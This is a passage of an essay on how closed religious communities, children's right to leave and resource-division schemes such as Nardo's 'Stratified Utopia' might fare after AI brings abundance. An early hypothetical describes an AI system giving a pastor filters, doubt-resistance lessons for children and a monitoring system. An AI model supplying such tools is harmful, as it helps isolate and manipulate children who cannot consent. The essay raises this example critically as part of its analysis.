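All these figures come from a world in which no community can shut out all outside influence. Another short online essay argues in four steps that AI could change this, even if AI systems remain obedient and power stays widely shared.

1. **The outside becomes more frightening.** AI makes media that are much harder to put down than today's, and social movements can test new messages at machine speed. At present it is worth a skilled manipulator's time to study a billionaire. Once AI labour is cheap enough compared with ordinary people's wealth, it becomes worth studying everyone. A stranger who flirts with the pastor's son might be following a plan on which an AI system spent the equivalent of years.
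2. **Isolation becomes easier.** Small communities have never had enough talented writers to hold their members' attention. AI could write them ten thousand novels as gripping as secular bestsellers, teach calculus brilliantly without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.
3. **Isolation no longer costs anything.** Abundance removes the financial penalty for a sheltered upbringing.
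4. **The elders don't die.** Long lives stop the turnover of generations that has often loosened a community's rules.

The writer imagines a pastor who asks an AI system how closer contact with AI will affect his congregation. The system answers that its members will lose their religion unless they use AI to defend it, and gives him filters, lessons that prepare children to resist doubt, and a monitoring system. Part of the congregation takes the advice and keeps its faith for a very long time. The writer isn't confident that this will happen, but thinks it could matter well beyond the congregation. For example, if the right to vote were limited to people who were alive at the time of the great change, such believers might remain an important voting bloc forever.

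The point about danger is the strongest, because it makes the parents partly right. If the world outside really is full of expert manipulators, a mother who limits her son's contact with it is doing what a sensible secular mother would do. A right to leave also means little if the first person he meets outside has spent months planning how to exploit him, so the common authority would need to keep some places safe for newcomers. But parents could filter out manipulators and still let their son learn how old the Earth is.

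The point about long lives is weaker, because long lives also give people more time to leave. If one member in a thousand left each year, about 6 per cent would have left after sixty years, which is close to the traditional Amish figure. After a thousand years, 63 per cent would have left. People might become more settled with age, so the chance of leaving would probably fall over time. But it would have to become extremely small for a community to keep nearly everybody for a thousand years. A strict community that refused life extension would also go on replacing its elders as before.

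### Would people change their minds on reflection?

Many people who think about the long-term future are more hopeful, and expect that believers with enough time and good information would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. They think homeschooling parents whose textbooks understate the age of rocks would eventually notice the error. After long reflection, they expect, most people would arrive at something like secular liberalism, or at least become open to changing their minds.

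The pessimistic writer replies that this describes the writer's friends better than it describes most people. Many people have a belief at the centre of their identity, and they will keep it even if it conflicts with the principle that they should believe what they would believe if they were wiser. A devout man who is told that a superintelligent system has found his faith to be unfounded will look for another that reaches the opposite conclusion. If he is told that meeting a variety of opinions would help his children reflect better, he will ask why reflecting better should be the goal.

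This is a guess about psychology, and the data on religious switching are some evidence against it, since many people have left the religion they were raised in. But they lived in societies that couldn't keep other ideas out, and their leaving doesn't show that they had reflected carefully. The hopeful view also assumes that reflection leads away from religion. A believer may expect that a secular person who reflected for a thousand years would come to God.

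In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give more general reasons to doubt that people's values will converge. People now agree about useful things such as health and wealth, but they may stop agreeing once scarcity ends. Few people have yet reflected much on their values, so similar views now don't show that people would still agree after much more reflection. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot are close after ten metres whichever way they went, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

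People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious institution until the federal government forced it to yield. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Someone who saw only the result could mistake it for agreement that Mormons and their neighbours had reached by reasoning. If abundance and AI let communities ignore their neighbours, their views may stop converging in this way.

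Better advice may not change this. Politicians choose advisers who share their general outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Believers could likewise ask an AI system to reflect for them but forbid it to question their creed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would regard a vastly more reflective version of themselves as an unappealing stranger. Even if that version were right, they might find its arguments as hard to follow as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would have found a lecture on online privacy.

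They also argue that the doubt remains whatever the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, those facts might seem so strange to most people that they would not act on them. If morality depends on what people would want after reflection, people who start in different places and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up agreeing.

These are good reasons not to postpone the whole problem in the hope that everybody will eventually agree. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether people would agree closely enough to bring about something near the best possible future. An archipelago needs much less agreement than that. Its members have to agree that no community may attack another and that adults may leave. People with very different beliefs already agree on both, though they disagree about what the archipelago's children should know.

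### Whose idealised preferences count?

One could try to settle the dispute by asking what the children would want if they were wise and well informed. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act on these idealised preferences where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

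In a closed community, they conflict once someone asks whose preferences to idealise. A newborn's preferences, if she has any, might nearly always favour intervention, while those of an adult like Leah rarely would. So a policy would change every island if it followed newborns' preferences, but hardly any if it followed adults'.

The newborn's answer is less informative than it seems, because it depends on the upbringing someone imagines for her. At one day old, Naomi wants milk, warmth and sleep. To work out what she would want as a wise adult, someone first has to choose where to imagine her growing up. She comes to love the settlement's hymns if she is raised there, or her freedom if she is raised in the city.

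It might help to imagine the two women Naomi could grow up to be and do only what both would endorse. Both would want her to be healthy and loved, and presumably to learn to read. They might disagree about the class on other ways of life, since the woman who grew up in the settlement could be grateful that nobody taught her about them. This method therefore supports some of what liberals want for children, but not the teaching about other ways of life, which closed communities resist most.

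It seems better to ask Naomi herself, more than once. She can say something useful at ten, more at fourteen, and a great deal at twenty-five if she has seen another way of life. In a long life, none of these answers has to be final. But outsiders can learn her own wishes from her answers only if she has some idea of what they are asking, so this solution depends on the information the elders want to withhold.

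### What a real right to leave would need

For a right to leave to work, a person who wants to go must be able to travel, and nobody may lock her in or threaten her. She also needs a home, an income and medical care when she arrives, and people to help her through the first lonely months. Abundance makes all of this affordable. Some of these conditions are compatible with a very strict way of life. The elders could accept the right to leave while still thinking that anyone who leaves is making a terrible mistake, and Amish churches that insist on voluntary baptism have a religious reason to accept it.

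Leavers also need a way to keep in touch with their families. The law can't require a mother to invite her daughter to dinner, and some churches regard shunning as a duty that may bring a sinner back. But the common authority could make sure that letters arrive and that people who regret leaving have a fair chance to ask for readmission. It could also prevent a community from keeping a woman's children simply because she has lost her faith. Many communities would dislike this last condition, but without it a mother's right to leave may be useless.

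Skills are harder to provide. A girl who may have to live outside the community needs the outsiders' language, arithmetic, and enough knowledge of ordinary life to manage there. A translation device could make up for some missing lessons if her elders don't control its translations. Naomi's elders would have to teach the language, giving up one of their main ways of keeping the settlement together. Communities that rely more on affection and belief to hold them together could accept the lessons, as many religious schools already do.

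A real right to leave also rules out techniques that remove the wish to go, such as altering a child's mind so that she can't imagine another life. The pastor who accepted the AI system's whole plan could not agree to this, but most believers could, because they don't hope for a faith that nobody could refuse.

Above all, a child has to learn that other people live differently and that she may join them when she is old enough. She has to hear this from someone her elders don't control and be able to ask questions in private. A visit of an hour or two a year might be enough, and the visitor could let the parents explain their own beliefs as well. A Christian homeschool that expects its pupils to meet unbelievers could accept these visits, but a community that survives only if its children never have such a conversation could not, even if the authority were generous about everything else.

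## Dividing resources and making up the losses

Many strict communities would refuse a yearly visitor who told their children about life elsewhere. Another compromise is to give each way of life its own territory and enough resources to last, which avoids that quarrel, at least at first. The writer who proposed a right to normalcy thought it might require something like the arrangement in Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025), an online essay about dividing up the universe.

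The essay contrasts ordinary values, which it calls mundane, with exotic ones. Someone with ordinary values wants to raise children, see friends at the weekend and be well thought of. Limited resources are enough to satisfy these wants, so a father with such values would gain nothing if the universe turned out to be ten times larger than he believed. Exotic values can always be satisfied further with more resources. A woman who wants as much happiness as possible, for example, can always use another galaxy. She doesn't mind how far away it is, or whether the happy people in it have bodies or run on computers.

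Nardo thinks that both sides can therefore have nearly everything they want. Ordinary values would govern the Earth and its surroundings, and exotic values would govern the distant galaxies, which nobody could reach for billions of years anyway. The essay sketches ten levels, moving outwards from the Earth. On the innermost level, people still drive to school and have ordinary jobs, but factory farming and extreme poverty are gone. Lifespans of centuries first appear two levels further out. Beyond that are simulated worlds and nonhuman minds, and the outermost level may contain only matter arranged to satisfy some ideal, with nobody to enjoy it.

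Religion falls on both sides of this division. Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges are on Earth, and no distant galaxy could replace them for people who hold them sacred. But the essay also lists the beatific vision, the direct sight of God, among exotic values, and a missionary church that thinks every soul counts would probably want more than one planet. A strict community fits the ordinary side best if it mainly wants to raise its own children.

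### Why the estimate is only 5 per cent

Nardo gives this future a chance of about 5 per cent, based on four premises with a rough probability for each:

- Resources go to the values that care most about them (75 per cent).
- Ordinary and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens (50 per cent).
- They still want different resources at that point (45 per cent).
- The division lasts (30 per cent).

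Multiplying the four figures gives 0.05, which is correct only if each figure is already conditional on the earlier premises being true. Nardo calls the multiplication naive.

The premise about resources is supposed to hold whether people divide the universe by trade, negotiation or war, or leave the division to an autocrat or a powerful AI. That seems too optimistic in the case of war. Nardo expects each side to use its strength to defend what it cares about most, but a reader of the essay expected one side to win everything, which is at least as likely. Influence could also become very unequal if one group, or an AI with aims of its own, came to dominate the rest.

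Aliens are a smaller worry. The essay cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets other civilisations after 200 million to 2 billion years and controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Nardo fears this might leave too little for ordinary values, but even 1 per cent of the lower figure is a thousand galaxies.

People's wants may change too. Someone who cares about being richer than his neighbours never has enough, and he might tell an AI system to make him as much money as possible. Nardo answers that people measure wealth by price, and that scarce land near Earth would be worth far more than the same amount of land elsewhere. The division also might not last, since a contract signed today may mean little to whoever controls those galaxies in a billion years.

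The same reader complained that the essay works backwards from an attractive picture, and Nardo accepted the criticism. But an unlikely arrangement could still be a good one, and for closed communities, whether it is good matters more than how likely it is.

### A future with nothing to mourn

Part of the case for the arrangement is what Nardo calls the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle, that nobody who pictures the best future should find a loss in it to mourn. A future that turned the Earth into machinery for producing bliss would fail this test, however much bliss it produced, because people who love ordinary life would mourn its loss. The principle explains much of the appeal of an opt-out.

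Preventing one group's loss sometimes means causing another's. Some people would mourn if the Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Nardo raises this case in the discussion below the essay and doesn't claim to solve it. The critical reader added that some people see wild nature as a mass of suffering, while others would find life under AI management a kind of torture. Nardo replied that people who worry so much about suffering usually care about it everywhere, so the distant galaxies matter far more to them than the Earth does. That may be true, but it doesn't help with people whose concern is local, such as a secular grandmother who grieves for her granddaughter in a strict settlement and won't be consoled by her side receiving a galaxy.

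Nardo also raises objections to the deal. Taking 99 per cent of the stars for one set of values seems greedy, though Nardo doubts that counting stars is a good way to judge a deal. Exotic values might deserve even more, if they can do more good with what they get. Some simple rules for acting under moral uncertainty would not divide resources. For example, a person who always follows the theory she finds most likely, and is 51 per cent sure of exotic values, would hand over everything, including the Earth.

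The most serious of these objections is that people's ordinary values might become more demanding on reflection, so a division based on what they want now would give them too little. The obvious precaution is to hold some galaxies in reserve.

### Working out a bargain

A simple model shows how few resources it might take to satisfy ordinary values. Let x be their share of all resources, and let their satisfaction be 1 − e^(−460.5x). This curve rises steeply and then flattens, so a share of 1 per cent gives 99 per cent satisfaction. Let exotic values be linear, so that their satisfaction equals the remaining share, 1 − x.

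| Share for ordinary values | Satisfaction of ordinary values | Satisfaction of exotic values | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 100% | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 0.980 |
| 1.33% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 0.985 |

An equal split leaves exotic values with half of what they want and gives ordinary values barely more than they would get from 1 per cent of the resources. The last row shows the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. Here both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, so the product is (1 − e^(−460.5x))(1 − x), which is largest when x is about 1.33 per cent.

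The result depends heavily on what would happen without a deal. Suppose the two sides would otherwise fight a war that destroyed 2 per cent of all resources and left exotic values with the other 98 per cent and ordinary values with nothing. Nash's solution then gives ordinary values only about 0.45 per cent, and their satisfaction drops to about 88 per cent. If each side would keep half without a deal, no deal is possible, because giving up any resources would very slightly reduce the satisfaction of ordinary values and the other side has nothing to offer in return.

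Nardo's own example avoids that deadlock by treating near and distant resources as different goods. Each side prefers a different kind and values it 100 times as much as the other. If each starts with half of both, it scores 50.5. If they swap so that each has all of its favourite kind, each scores 100. Even equals can therefore gain a great deal from trading, as long as they want different things.

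A real sect of three hundred people would have almost no bargaining power. Its share would depend on other people's goodwill, but it helps that the sect would need few resources. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a small fraction of all resources could bring about a nearly ideal future according to many easily satisfied views, and they think humanity should aim to provide it. This is a good argument for leaving the settlement its land, since it doesn't depend on the settlement's power to bargain.

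### Moral trade

Neither side in such a bargain has to change its mind about what matters. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to Paul's cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the deal has made the world better.

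Even opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the two gifts would cancel out, they agree to send both to Oxfam instead. The deal can still work if they are somewhat overconfident about their own campaigns. If Rebecca thinks her campaign uses money twice as well as his, she would value the two gifts together as much as a single $500 gift to her campaign. The deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam, so she should still agree if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in her campaign.

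A settlement and a nearby city could make similar deals. The city might stop flying drones over the settlement on the Sabbath if the elders let a nurse visit every month. Each side would be giving up something it cares little about. But as Ord notes, people who trade freely will refuse any deal that seems worse to them than no deal. Elders who believe that learning the outsiders' language endangers a child's soul may refuse to allow lessons in it, whatever the city offers.

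Trade works best when the parties want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both come close to the best future they can imagine. Trade can be harder between people with similar values. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, each has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with the other. Two groups that both want as much as possible of what they value also have little to trade, unless one thing can satisfy both, such as a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

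Timing and procedure also matter. People who are not yet rich may settle for a deal that secures their ordinary wants. Once they have those, their remaining wants may grow with their resources, in which case they will ask for much more. Majority rule could also prevent a good trade, since a majority might ban something it hardly cares about but a minority loves.

### Threats

Threats could undo most of the gains from trade. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. The animals suffer if he refuses, and if he pays, he loses resources he would have used well. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

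MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could ruin the future on any view that gives bad things much more weight than good ones. The same goes for views on which the value of good things levels off separately from the disvalue of bad things. If people could prevent such threats, compromise would fail mainly on views whose demands grow in line with resources. But MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last.

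Threats are likely in closed communities because outsiders care about children whom the elders control. Suppose that a city offers a settlement extra land for every child it teaches the common language. Honest elders would accept the offer and teach the children, but cunning elders who already planned to teach half of them would stop all the lessons until the city gave land for every child. Rewarding better treatment of children can thus also reward threats to treat them badly. The safest answer is a legal minimum standard of treatment that communities must meet without a reward.

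### What a border leaves unsettled

A generous division might give Leah's settlement a whole planet, but her daughter Naomi would still grow up at 60 instead of 100 if the critics are right about her upbringing. In the model of the bargain, ordinary values were 99 per cent satisfied, but these are the values of the people who bargain, which a baby can't do. Ord postpones the question of whether a trade could be bad for people who take no part in it, but for closed communities that question has to be answered first. Dividing territory sets a boundary for outsiders and leaves open what adults may do to the children who live inside it.

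Nardo's plan could make matters worse for those children because it includes firewalls, which stop information from the outer levels from reaching the inner ones. Firewalls protect people near Earth from interference by strange and powerful neighbours, and let them go on caring about a birthday party without comparing it to a project the size of a galaxy. An adult who asked for such a barrier, knowing what lay behind it, would have little to complain about, but a child raised inside it might never learn that there was anything outside to ask about.

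Nardo admits that people on the inner levels have worse lives by most standards of welfare, that the plan sacrifices some of their welfare for tradition and freedom, and that this seems unjust. The barriers would also break the means rule if the planners knew that residents would be better off knowing the truth but hid it to keep the region as it is. They would not break the rule if they were only for the residents' peace of mind.

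The participant who raised the objection about Christian homeschools offered a compromise and hoped that people could work out the details shortly before the great change. Another participant replied that this would be a bad time to do ethics and that people should instead make time for longer reflection. Some possible repairs are already clear enough to test. Each must ensure that nobody ends up worse off than she would be with the best upbringing available, unless she consents or her loss serves no one's aim.

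### Admitting only adults who consent

Enclosed convents already admit only people who ask to join as adults. Nardo doesn't propose this rule for a whole region, but it could easily be extended to one. Everyone there would have seen something of life elsewhere and chosen to come. Some might be worse off than they would be outside, but their informed consent would remove the objection.

Communities that depend on converts tend to shrink. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, had several thousand American members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. Long lives would make recruitment much easier. If one member in a thousand left or died each year, a settlement of 1,000 would need only one recruit a year from a population of perhaps a hundred billion. The settlement could keep its ploughing, hymns and plain dress for as long as anyone wanted them.

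The community would no longer bring up children in the faith, which many devout parents value most. A couple who wanted a baby would have to move away. The repair fully satisfies the means rule, but it preserves the customs of a community like the Amish but not its families.

### Better health with the same beliefs

The innermost level of *Stratified Utopia* keeps ordinary life and removes its worst cruelties. In a settlement, this could mean better medicine, safer machinery and quick rescue from a fire, while the school and the church stay as they are. There is almost no objection to this, and it might raise Naomi from 60 to 75.

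She would still be 25 below the life she could have had, and the elders would still be keeping the outsiders' language from her so that she stays, so her smaller loss would serve the same purpose. This repair meets the means rule only if poor health and danger account for the whole gap. Someone who thinks welfare is pleasant experience might believe they do, but someone who puts much weight on knowledge could not.

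Medical treatment can also conflict with religious belief. Parents who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds will not regard a transfusion for their son as a neutral improvement, and curing him in secret would deceive them. In Nardo's scheme, long lives begin two levels further out, so the people nearest the Earth would presumably still die at about eighty. If a longer life would be good for them, missing out on it may be their greatest loss.

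### Compensation later in life

Nardo suggests compensating people on the inner levels afterward for their lower welfare. A woman who dies there could wake up on a better level, provided she would endorse this on reflection. Alternatively, a machine could copy her during her life, so that one copy stays and the other leaves.

Equal treatment from then on does not fully compensate people for what they have already lost. Suppose a year outside is worth 1 and a year in the settlement is worth 0.6. After eighty years in the settlement, Naomi is 32 behind a woman of the same age who has always lived outside. If she then lives another 920 years exactly as outsiders do, she is still 32 behind when she dies. To catch up, she needs either 32 extra years or 920 years worth about 1.035 each. Over such a long life, this would require little from other people.

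If Naomi does catch up, she is no worse off over her whole life, so nobody has broken the means rule. She might still object that others used her, as a conscript might even if the king compensated him for his wounds. She might also never receive the compensation. Nardo would respect the wishes of anyone who thinks that death should be final, but Naomi may think so only because of the upbringing that she is owed compensation for. If barriers hide the outer levels from her, nobody can ask her in advance, so someone has to guess what she would want. A devout woman who expected to meet God when she died may not feel compensated if she wakes up in a clinic.

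Copying a person doesn't solve the problem either. The copy who stays in the settlement gains nothing from the other copy's centuries of happiness, just as she would gain nothing from a twin sister's.

### Companions who feel nothing

One participant in the online exchange suggested that anyone who needs suffering people to help could enter a simulation that seems to contain some. A simulation could likewise provide a settlement with children. An elderly teacher might spend her days among simulated pupils who sing, fidget and ask questions but have no experiences. Only the teacher could be worse off, and she chose to be there, so the arrangement would not break the means rule.

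The teacher may not want this. If she teaches in order to save souls, pupils without souls are useless to her. The pupils might also have feelings after all, since nobody knows how to prove that such a figure feels nothing. If there were a 1 per cent chance that they do, a settlement with 1,000 of them would have a 1 per cent chance of containing a thousand children whom everyone treats as props.

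The worst use of such companions would be to surround a real child with them so that she never made a friend who might lead her away. This would deprive her of real friendship as a means of keeping her in the settlement.

### A time limit

Nardo considers dividing the universe by time instead of distance. Ordinary values might have the first million years, and then exotic values would take over everywhere, including Earth. Nardo rejects this because someone would eventually arrive to tell people's remote descendants that their time was up, and turn them and their holy places into something else.

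A milder limit might let a settlement keep its school for another fifty years. Fewer children would lose out overall, but at twenty births a year, a thousand would still be born in that time, and each would lose as much as Naomi does. The means rule protects every one of them, so promising that they will be the last isn't enough.

It would be better to tie the limit to people than to a date. Everyone alive at the great change could keep the old life for as long as they lived, while children born later would learn the common language and hear about other ways of life. Leah could go on farming and praying, perhaps for a thousand years, among grandchildren raised under different rules. She would lose the power to decide what they learn, which she may consider the most important part of the life an opt-out promised her. But the lessons would work just as well if she didn't mind them, so her loss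 would be a side effect, which the means rule allows. That distinction will not comfort her if she believes the lessons put her grandchildren's souls at risk.
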